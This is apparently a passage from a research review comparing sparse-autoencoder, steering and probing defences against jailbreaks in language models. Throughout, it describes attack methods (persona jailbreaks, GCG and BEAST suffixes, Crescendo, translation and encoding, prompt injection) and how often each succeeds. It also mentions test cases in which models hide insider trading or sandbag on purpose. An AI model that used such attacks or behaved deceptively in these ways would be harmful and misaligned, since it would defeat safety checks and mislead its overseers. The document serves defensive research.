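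The feature and strength were chosen without using multi-turn attacks, so Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over a conversation, was new to the defence. The WildGuard results are a less independent test because the choice used a sample from the same collection. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Defence | Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | Crescendo success | Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) |
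|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At a strength of 10, refusals rose by 32 points on unsafe prompts and by 35 points on safe ones, which is close to pure broad suppression. The system prompt reduced Crescendo's success more than either strength did, with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

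O’Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage than amplifying the refusal feature. The losses therefore probably come from pushing one feature far beyond its usual strength, whatever the feature represents. The comparison didn't include a dense vector, so we can't tell whether dense steering would have done better.

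### Simple baselines and better-chosen features

AxBench compares SAE steering with dense steering on 500 topics at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 models. The topics were the automatic labels of SAE features. For each topic, Wu and colleagues steered with the feature that had that label and, separately, with a difference of means computed from 144 labelled examples. A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the topic. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

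Prompting scored 0.89 on average, the difference of means 0.24 and the SAE feature 0.17. This is the opposite of what Assogba and colleagues found for jailbreaks. But steering with a single feature whose label may be wrong is a weak form of sparse steering, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the labels.

Choosing features by how well they detect a topic did not improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each topic, average detection AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.16.

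Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results with a different selection rule. They compared each feature's activity on Stack Exchange posts with the tags users had given them, and kept the 50 best matches among the features that scored well on a measure of influence over the output. On several forums, steering these features in Gemma-2-9B scored about as high as the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, though prompting still did better.

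Removing the influence measure reduced the scores only modestly. Even with the original automatic labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so the improvement did not come only from clearer labels. But prompting also scored higher on the new topics, perhaps because those topics were simpler, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun the difference of means on them. Their study shows that the choice of features matters a lot, but not that good features beat a good dense vector.

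He et al. reported that a sparse method beat a dense one on refusal. On 200 plain harmful requests, the refusal rate was 94% without steering, 99% with dense steering (a difference of means) and 100% with sparse steering (selected features). The two methods differed by only two prompts, but the sparse one caused fewer grammatical errors. Averaged over three tasks, errors per hundred tokens rose from 0.78 without steering to 0.95 with sparse steering and 1.18 with dense steering.

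The conference version of the study by Assogba and colleagues provides the best additional evidence on unseen jailbreaks. Against the adaptive attack PAIR, and within the ten-point limit on usefulness, CC-Delta scored 3 to 15 points higher on safety than contrastive activation addition (CAA). This lead was larger on every model than it had been over the twelve fixed attacks. However, neither method made the models safe, as the best score was 36 out of 100, on Qwen.

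This version also adds an ablation that uses matched tokens but ranks features only by the size of their shift, which made the trade-off on Llama substantially worse. This supports the selection-procedure explanation, since the SAE, tokens and training pairs were all the same.

### Dense defences against unseen attacks

Several dense methods also generalize to unseen attacks. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary steering vectors computed from some classes of jailbreak also worked against others. More elaborate methods train against simulated attacks on the model's activations.

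Latent adversarial training fine-tunes the model while an adversary disturbs its activations. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<6}\ \big[L_\theta(x,\delta,y)-L_\theta(x,\delta,\tilde y)\big]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the loss on a reply after the adversary adds $\delta$ to the model's activations. The adversary looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the harmless reply anyway. Assogba and colleagues ran this for 500 steps, with disturbances at four points in the network. They mention no jailbreak templates in the training data, so it probably included none of the twelve test attacks.

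| Model | CC-Delta: safety | CC-Delta: change in usefulness | Latent adversarial training: safety | Latent adversarial training: change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.3 | −3.4 | 91.3 | −8.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | −3.9 | 99.3 | −23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | −3.9 | 99.8 | −48.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.4 | −5.3 | 79.5 | −1.7 |

On Qwen, latent adversarial training was safer and less damaging than CC-Delta. On Llama, its near-perfect safety score means little because fluency fell to 32%. The comparison is uneven, since the CC-Delta figures are for the ten-point limit while latent adversarial training has one fixed setting. Latent adversarial training also had about twice as much training data and could change the weights. Still, the Qwen result shows that a defence doesn't need a sparse basis to work against new attacks with little damage to the model.

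*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) is closer to ordinary steering, and its training uses no jailbreak prompts. It relies on a technique from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), which searches for changes to an early layer that alter later activations as much as possible. Some of these changes overrode the model's safety training, so researchers can produce jailbroken activations without writing a jailbreak.

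The defence alternates between two steps. The first moves the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses in directions that simulate a jailbreak. The second trains a steering field to push the simulated activations back towards refusal while leaving the activations of harmless prompts alone. Because the simulated attacks adapt to the current defence, training concentrates on its weak points.

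A steering field applies a different vector at each point in activation space. A machine-written summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* describes how this works. A small network $f$ gives each activation a score, which is high where the model refuses, and the defence moves the activation uphill in several small steps:

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

The step size is $\eta$. If $f$ were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would be ordinary steering with a fixed vector. With a non-linear $f$, the method can take very small steps for a recipe request and large ones for a jailbreak, which neither CC-Delta nor CAA can do.

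Across three models and six attack families, most attack success rates were below 5%. According to the summary, however, the steered models also refused 16–23% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An attacker who searched for activations where the steering is weak raised the average harmfulness score on Mistral-7B from 7 to 16, compared with 63 for the undefended model.

The summary also reports that, on Mistral-7B, an existing dense method trained on real jailbreaks had harmfulness scores between 2 and 8 on jailbreak families in its training set but above 30 on others. Together, these results suggest that dense steering transfers badly when its training data are narrow and well when they cover many possible changes to the activations. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' theoretical result that non-linear predictors need training environments that roughly cover the space of possible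 environments.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a dense method that needs only pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, much like CC-Delta. It fine-tunes a model to have the same activations on both prompts in a pair. In tests on five reasoning models, it was competitive with other training-based defences against prompt injection. Paired prompts can evidently be useful without an SAE, although prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaks.

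Sparsity is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it may reduce the need for broader training. CC-Delta needs five wrappers and one added vector, whereas the strongest dense defences need adversarial training and change either the weights or the form of the steering. If jailbreaks share a cause, both approaches could succeed by targeting it, the dense methods through varied training and the sparse one through selection. But the dense methods could also succeed by covering many separate causes.

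### Passing whole activations through an SAE

Saiyed and colleagues replaced the whole activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. They attacked their six models with both GCG and BEAST, which builds suffixes by searching over likely tokens without using gradients. Both attacks could optimize directly against the model with the SAE in place. GCG's median success rate was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it, while BEAST's was 19.35% without it and 9.7% with it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on each model, without and then with the SAE.

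| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix | BEAST suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 → 8.3 | 53.2 → 23.9 | 13.8 → 6.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 → 1.8 | 77.3 → 38.1 | 16.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 → 33.5 | 74.8 → 41.5 | 31.2 → 16.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 18.8 → 26.1 | 49.5 → 14.2 | 12.4 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 21.6 → 10.1 | 43.1 → 5.5 | 22.5 → 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 → 16.1 | 53.2 → 16.1 | 26.0 → 8.8 |

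The BEAST results provide little evidence about robustness, because BEAST barely worked. Its suffixes did better than no suffix on only one of the six undefended models, and by less than a point. GCG was an effective attack, and the SAE weakened it. On the two Llama models and Mistral, the suffixes GCG found against the SAE version did no better than no suffix.

The SAE also made five of the six models less likely to fulfil a harmful request with no suffix. The models may have refused more, or the reconstruction may have made their answers worse. Saiyed and colleagues report no test of general ability that would distinguish between these explanations.

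The SAE's layer strongly affected how often jailbreak suffixes transferred. Saiyed and colleagues tested suffixes optimized against the original Gemma-2 9B on versions with an SAE inserted at different layers. The suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE at layer 7 stopped every transferred suffix, while one at layer 23 left the success rate almost unchanged (59.6%, against 58.8% without an SAE). Saiyed and colleagues recommend intermediate layers as a compromise, because early insertion can disturb the model in other ways.

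### The bottleneck hypothesis

Saiyed and colleagues explain these results by a "representational bottleneck". An SAE forces each activation through a small number of features, which leaves the suffix search fewer useful directions to exploit. On Llama-3 8B, GCG's gradients were more similar from one step to the next with the SAE than without it (a cosine similarity of 0.80 against 0.50), and the attack's loss was about 31% higher. The search seemed to keep moving in the same direction without making progress.

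There is good evidence that the SAE makes attacks harder to optimize, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number of directions available to them. With the SAE, the gradients on Llama occupied about 9% fewer effective dimensions. On Gemma-2 9B, the number of effective dimensions did not change significantly, even though the attack's loss rose by 62%.

The SAE keeps every active feature, whether it represents harmful intent, role-play or punctuation, and deletes only the reconstruction error. Nobody uses examples of attacks to choose among the features, so this mechanism has little to do with selecting causes. It could make suffixes harder to find even if no two attacks shared a cause.

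Disrupting jailbreaks may not require sparsity. Optimized suffixes are strange strings that have to produce a precise effect, so many kinds of distortion could plausibly break them. *Between the Bars* (2024) found that gradient-based jailbreaks are far from a model's usual inputs, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning, although they cause structured changes in its activations. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 0% by adding random noise to the model's input vectors. They did not test whether noise or another distortion of the same size as the SAE's error would work as well as the SAE.

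Fragility most easily explains why old suffixes fail on a model with an SAE. It explains less when the attacker can optimize against the SAE, because a search could find suffixes that work despite a fixed distortion. But GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps will help, and an SAE makes those estimates less reliable because its features switch on and off abruptly. Coarse rounding of the activations might have the same effect.

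Ordinary jailbreaks are a useful check because they don't depend on a precise string of tokens. Saiyed and colleagues tested 1,500 black-box prompts from three collections. With the SAE, the mean success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% by one automatic grader, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% by another. By a third method, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the rate was about 96% with and without the SAE. These reductions are much smaller than those for GCG, as one would expect if the SAE mainly disrupts fragile suffixes.

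### Why sparsity matters for one method and not the other

Sparser SAEs gave a stronger defence when Saiyed and colleagues inserted them in Gemma-2 9B, where transferred suffixes succeeded between 0.9% and 21.2% of the time, but Assogba and colleagues found no such trend for steering selected features. The two results are compatible because the interventions change different parts of the activation:

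$$\text{Insertion: } h\leftarrow h-e \qquad\qquad \text{CC-Delta: } h\leftarrow h+v$$

Insertion removes the reconstruction error $e$, which tends to be larger for a sparser SAE. If an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, insertion moves a typical activation by about 32% of its distance from the average activation, compared with 59% if the SAE leaves 35% unexplained. The trend in Gemma therefore tracks distortion as much as sparsity.

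CC-Delta adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so a sparser SAE does not distort the activation more. L0 affects only which directions are available for building $v$, and researchers can compensate by changing the number of features and the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen also add the error back, and sparsity made little difference in their experiments either.

Sparsity accounts for the smaller part of the effect in Gemma. Without an SAE, the same kind of suffix succeeded 77.3% of the time. The least sparse SAE reduced that by 56 points, and the sparsest reduced it by another 20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256, a difference of about four prompts out of 218. Comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different numbers of active features would show whether sparsity has any effect beyond distortion.

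## Probing experiments under new jailbreaks

The results of steering experiments depend on the strength and side effects of the intervention as well as the choice of features. Probes are simpler because they only read activations. If a few features represent what all attacks have in common, a probe restricted to those features should still work on new jailbreaks, while a dense probe should pick up details of the training attacks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made almost exactly this prediction and tested it, but the dense probe was nearly perfect on the new data and the sparse probes were worse.

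### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. The label depended on the request rather than the model's answer, so a harmful prompt was labeled "harmful" even if its jailbreak worked.

Smith and colleagues made both harmful and harmless prompts hard to recognize. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests so that the requests looked less harmful, and they put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in that text. The test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

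| | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench, harmless prompts that models often refuse, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM persona, "cocky genius" persona, role-play in a coming-of-age show, GCG suffix | Evil Confidant persona, a "Google" prompt from the jailbreaker Pliny |
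| Harmless tasks | Count the words, ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals, find synonyms |

All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The dense probe was a linear classifier on those activations. The sparse probes used 1 to 50 features from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, or from versions the team had fine-tuned on chat data. The team chose the features either by the difference in average activation strength between the two classes or with an $\ell_1$ penalty, with similar results.

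The measure was AUROC (called AUC earlier), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful prompts flagged against the share of harmless prompts flagged at every threshold for calling a prompt harmful.

For example, suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Even with a high AUROC, a threshold chosen on the training data may fail on a new jailbreak, because the jailbreak could lower all the scores without changing their order.

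| Probe | New examples like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Clearly below the dense probe | Below the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense, on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between sparse and dense probes. Using few features was not the only problem. The probe on the SAE reconstructions could combine every direction in the dictionary, but it still ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly on the shifted data, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations.

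By the strict definition, Evil Confidant is a new template and not a new attack family, because the training data already contained two other personas. This made the test less demanding, and the dense probe may have transferred partly because the attacks were similar. The shifted data also changed three things at once, so the scores don't show how much of the sparse probes' loss came from the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had already removed some shortcuts from the training data, which they think helped the dense probe too. This left less room for a sparse probe to gain an advantage by ignoring shortcuts.

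### Noise, spurious correlations and true signal

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples. Spurious correlations, or shortcuts, hold throughout the training distribution but fail when the data change, while true signal holds in both settings.

A probe that had learned noise would do worse on new examples of the same kind as its training data. The dense probe and the 20-feature probes both did almost perfectly on such examples, so noise can't explain the gap between them on shifted data. This is evidence against the noise-reduction explanation. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates at each layer, so the dense probe had nearly as many weights as training examples, yet it did not noticeably overfit. A difference of means is calculated differently from a probe, but a few thousand prompts were evidently enough to find a good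 dense direction.

The original prediction assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE gives each concept its own feature or a small cluster. Smith and colleagues list four ways in which this could be wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even of the concepts that the model itself uses.
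- It may be a simple function of them, but the SAE may have learned the concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The dictionary may represent shortcuts just as well as true signal, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the signal.

They suspect a mixture of explanations. The reconstruction result fits the missing-directions explanation well. Discarding the SAE's error lowered AUROC about 27 times as much on the shifted data as on familiar data, as we would expect if the error contained signal that the probe needs only once shortcuts stop working. But the SAE may also reconstruct unfamiliar prompts less accurately.

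The most serious problem for the shared-cause explanation is that shortcuts may have accurate features of their own, because a better SAE would not fix this. If most of the training jailbreaks use role-play, a probe may rely on an accurate role-play feature as a shortcut. The earlier example with recognition of harm $H$ and a shortcut $S$ had the same problem, because both variables were available separately and the one-feature rule used $S$.

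The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, more than it tests SAEs. Marks considered the arguments for that claim fairly weak, and argued that sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones even with a flawless dictionary. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still implies a failure to find the right concepts. The objection makes the result more relevant to jailbreak defences, because the claim Marks describes is close to the shared-cause explanation.

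### Translated prompts and features that are too narrow

The best result for sparse features came from Anthropic in 2024. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful questions about bioweapons. One test set contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64. On this set, the classifier that used SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one that used ordinary activations. Translation and encoding are common jailbreak methods, so this is close to a test on an unseen attack family.

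On prompts written by people, however, the features did no better than the activations, and in Claude 3 Sonnet they did slightly worse. The score of 0.96 also came from a specialized dictionary, whose training mix was about 90% biology text.

The dense baseline may have been weak too. Bricken and colleagues summarized each prompt by each feature's maximum activation on any token. This makes sense for a feature, since a high maximum means that its concept appeared somewhere in the prompt. They did the same with each coordinate of the dense activations, but a coordinate rarely represents a single concept, so its maximum means little.

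Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tested it on 60 other classification datasets. SAE probes that used the maximum beat dense probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets. When the comparison also included dense probes that learn which tokens to weight, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

For eight of their 113 datasets, they tested the probes on altered data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

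A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature tracked the right phrase, so it was not a shortcut in the usual sense, but it worked only in English. A feature for weapons could have the same weakness if an attacker writes the request in a cipher.

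Kantamneni and colleagues then checked whether shortcuts also contributed to the losses. On three of the tasks, they asked a language model to rank the top eight features by relevance, based on descriptions of what activated them. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the data, so narrow features seem to have been a bigger problem than shortcuts.

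Nobody has directly tested why features transferred across languages for Bricken and colleagues but not here. A bioweapons prompt contains many relevant concepts, so a classifier that can use hundreds of features may have access to some that respond in any language, whereas the "living room" task depended mostly on one phrase. Specialized training of the dictionary may also have helped. If the number of features explains the difference, that is a reason to steer tens or hundreds of features, as Assogba and colleagues did, rather than one.

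Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in conditions where a cleaner basis should help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. Together with the DeepMind result, this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that SAE features help in general by reducing noise, at least for detection.

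### Good features that the usual search misses

A dictionary may contain features that generalize even if a sparse probe doesn't find them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for features that show whether a question is answerable. They chose features using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on four other kinds of question, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

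On the original kind of question, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and dense probes about 90%. Neither type was reliable on other datasets. A few features matched the dense probe on one similar dataset, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrity questions, but a search on the original questions had not selected them. Combining more of the selected features improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on the other questions. This is more encouraging for SAEs than the DeepMind result, but it means that success depends mostly on how the features are selected.

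How well a probe generalizes also depends on the property it detects. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, rather than to detect harmful intent. The probes often failed on attack methods held out of training.

### Choosing a subspace in another basis

If selection matters so much, it should also help without an SAE. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and computing them requires no labels. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 15.

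Researchers used 231 role-play responses to train probes to detect deception, then tested the probes on other kinds of deception. In one test, the model acted as a trader and could hide its use of insider information. In another, called sandbagging, it deliberately did badly on certain tasks. A third test was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find the components that transfer. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on the new data. They always fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data, and measured the final score on new examples that the search had not used.

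| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, about 15 components from the greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the two harder tests, the probe used 14 or 15 components on average and did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. On the easier third test, the search needed only eight. The same number of components chosen by variance did far worse on both harder tests, so having fewer dimensions was not enough. This counts against noise reduction as the main reason for the improvement.

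The role-play probe's weights did not indicate which components would transfer. Using only the components with the largest weights worked about as well as the full probe. Of the 15 with the largest weights, only one was in the greedy set for the insider trading report and only one in the set for sandbagging. A defender who ranks features by how well they separate the training data could therefore miss nearly all the useful ones.

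Components that separated the new data well could also be bad choices. Yoo and Skapars selected the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on sandbagging, then refitted the weights on role-play. The refitted probe did worse than chance on sandbagging, probably because some components distinguish honest from deceptive responses in both datasets, but high values indicate deception in one and honesty in the other. The shortcut $S$ reversed in the same way when $c$ changed from 1 to −1. Components transfer when their relation to the label is stable, which is consistent with the theory of invariant prediction.

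The greedy search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so a defender could not use it against an unseen jailbreak. The 19 components in the table came from a more practical method, in which a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it might apply elsewhere. The method closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging.

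These results come from one model and one small training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not steer with the components. The results still show that a small transferable subspace can exist in a basis that was not trained to be sparse. This supports the selection-procedure explanation, although the shared-cause explanation also requires such a subspace.

The dense probe in the DeepMind study needed no selection, probably because its training data were varied. The data included four jailbreaks and harmless prompts with alarming content, all of which make shortcuts less effective, while the deception probe was trained only on role-play. CC-Delta's five wrappers are closer to the narrow case, where careful selection can help more.

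### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

Even a perfect probe may not be useful for steering. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates:

$$x_1 = m + c + e, \qquad x_2 = c$$

Here $m$ is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, $c$ depends on the surrounding text and has variance 4, and $e$ is noise with variance 1. Both $c$ and $e$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of $m$. In later layers, $x_1$ determines whether the model refuses and $x_2$ determines how long the answer is.

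The average difference between harmful and harmless requests, $\Delta\mu$, lies entirely along $x_1$. But $x_1$ alone is a mediocre detector because $c$ varies so much. The best linear probe allows for this by using the covariance $\Sigma$ within each class:

$$\Delta\mu=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

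This probe computes $x_1-x_2$, which cancels $c$ exactly. The table compares three directions, each scaled to length 1.

| Direction | AUROC as a probe | Change in refusal signal when added | Change in length signal when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0.74 | +1 | 0 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.92 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.50 | 0 | +1 |

Of the directions in the first two rows, the best probe is the worse steering vector. It gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, although $x_2$ carries no information about harm by itself and has no influence on refusal, so part of the vector's length produces only a side effect.

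If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were SAE features, a one-feature probe would perform clearly worse than a dense probe, but steering that one feature would still be the right intervention. Sparse features can therefore be worse for detection and still be good for steering. In this example, however, a dense difference of means would give the same steering vector. Sparse steering has an advantage only if $x_2$ also shifts in the training data, for instance because every jailbreak in the set is long.

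The example depends on what the later layers do. If they computed refusal from $x_1-x_2$, the best probe would also be the best steering vector. A probe can't distinguish these cases because it measures only which information is present, not how the model uses it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two uses diverge in three language models. They compared a range of directions of the form

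$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for covariance, and a very large one gives the difference of means. For a fair comparison, the strength of each direction was set so that all directions changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them steered 27–56% more strongly. This gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

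A difference of means can also be a poor steering vector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and people. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but the model often made up an answer. Adding the difference of means made it do so more often.

They also found an SAE feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline more questions. A different direction did, one taken from the model's output weights for words such as "No" and "cannot". It was almost perpendicular to the direction that detected invented names (a cosine of 0.12). For another behaviour, putting JSON output inside a code block, the same direction could be used to both detect and control it.

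Wu and colleagues' result that better detectors did not steer better was therefore not just a peculiarity of their topics.

### What the two studies of layer 20 show about each other

The DeepMind probe study and CC-Delta had unusually similar setups. Both used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and both trained on the AIM persona. Evil Confidant was a held-out attack for the probes but a training attack for CC-Delta. Both used AdvBench requests, though the probe study used them only in the shifted test. The remaining differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

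| | DeepMind probes | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | Harmful and harmless | The same harmful request, plain and wrapped |
| Dense method | Trained classifier | Difference of means |
| SAE's reconstruction error | Left out of the SAE-based probes | Added back |
| Measure | Ranking of prompts | Content of the model's answers |

A trained classifier can learn to cancel irrelevant variation, as the direction $x_1-x_2$ does, but a difference of means can't. The success of DeepMind's dense probe therefore gives little reason to expect dense steering with a difference of means to transfer equally well. The probing study would have needed to test a difference of means as well for its results to be comparable to steering.

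The two studies also look for different features. An ideal feature for detecting harmful intent would have the same strength with and without a jailbreak. CC-Delta selects features that change, so it would give that feature a score of zero. A few features might therefore still capture the effect of a jailbreak, even though a few features failed to capture harmful intent.

The probing result undermines the idea that sparsity alone explains generalization to unseen jailbreaks. In this model, at this layer and with these dictionaries, restricting a probe to a few features did not make it rely on true signal over shortcuts. If CC-Delta's features are better, it is probably because they were selected by matching tokens and requiring consistent shifts. The reconstruction result also suggests that some information about harm lies outside the dictionary. CC-Delta preserves that information by adding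 the reconstruction error back, but can't strengthen it.

Assogba and colleagues found that steering SAE features with CC-Delta outperformed steering with a dense difference of means on all four models, including this one. This shows that sparse probes are a poor guide to whether SAE features are useful for defence, but not that the SAE isolated harmful intent after all.

The dense probe's near-perfect score also bears on the shared-cause explanation, because it shows that Gemma still represented harmful intent at layer 20 well enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones under jailbreaks the probe had never seen. The jailbreaks evidently didn't erase this representation, but they may have weakened it, or left it intact and acted on its link to refusal. AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a jailbroken request can lose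 much of its score and still rank above every harmless prompt.

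## Shortcut features found and removed

Smith and colleagues suspected that SAE dictionaries represent shortcuts just as well as true signal, and researchers who looked for shortcut features have found many. A sparse basis can make a shortcut easy to see and delete, but someone still has to recognize it as a shortcut. An automatic ranking can easily select the shortcut instead of removing it.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

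In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other data that the model processes). Researchers usually test such classifiers on a random share of the prompts, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Fomin also held out one dataset at a time, training the classifiers on all the others and testing them on the one held out.

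A dense linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual test and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any signal that identified one of them also predicted the label. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop.

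SAE features did not solve the problem. On Llama, a classifier using them did worse than the dense probe, with an AUC of only 0.838 on the held-out datasets. The classifier read an earlier layer than the dense probe, but a dense probe at that layer was about as accurate as the original. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features did better than dense activations, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3%.

Fomin then trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 86.4% using dense activations from the same layer, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Part of the gap between the two may come from the SAE having 131,072 features, while the dense activations have 4,096 coordinates. Still, the sparse basis retained the signals that a classifier needs to take a shortcut.

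A new dataset may contain attack families that the training data already covered. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 71% to 70%, perhaps because some of the mixed datasets still contained jailbreaks.

### Shortcut features and stable features

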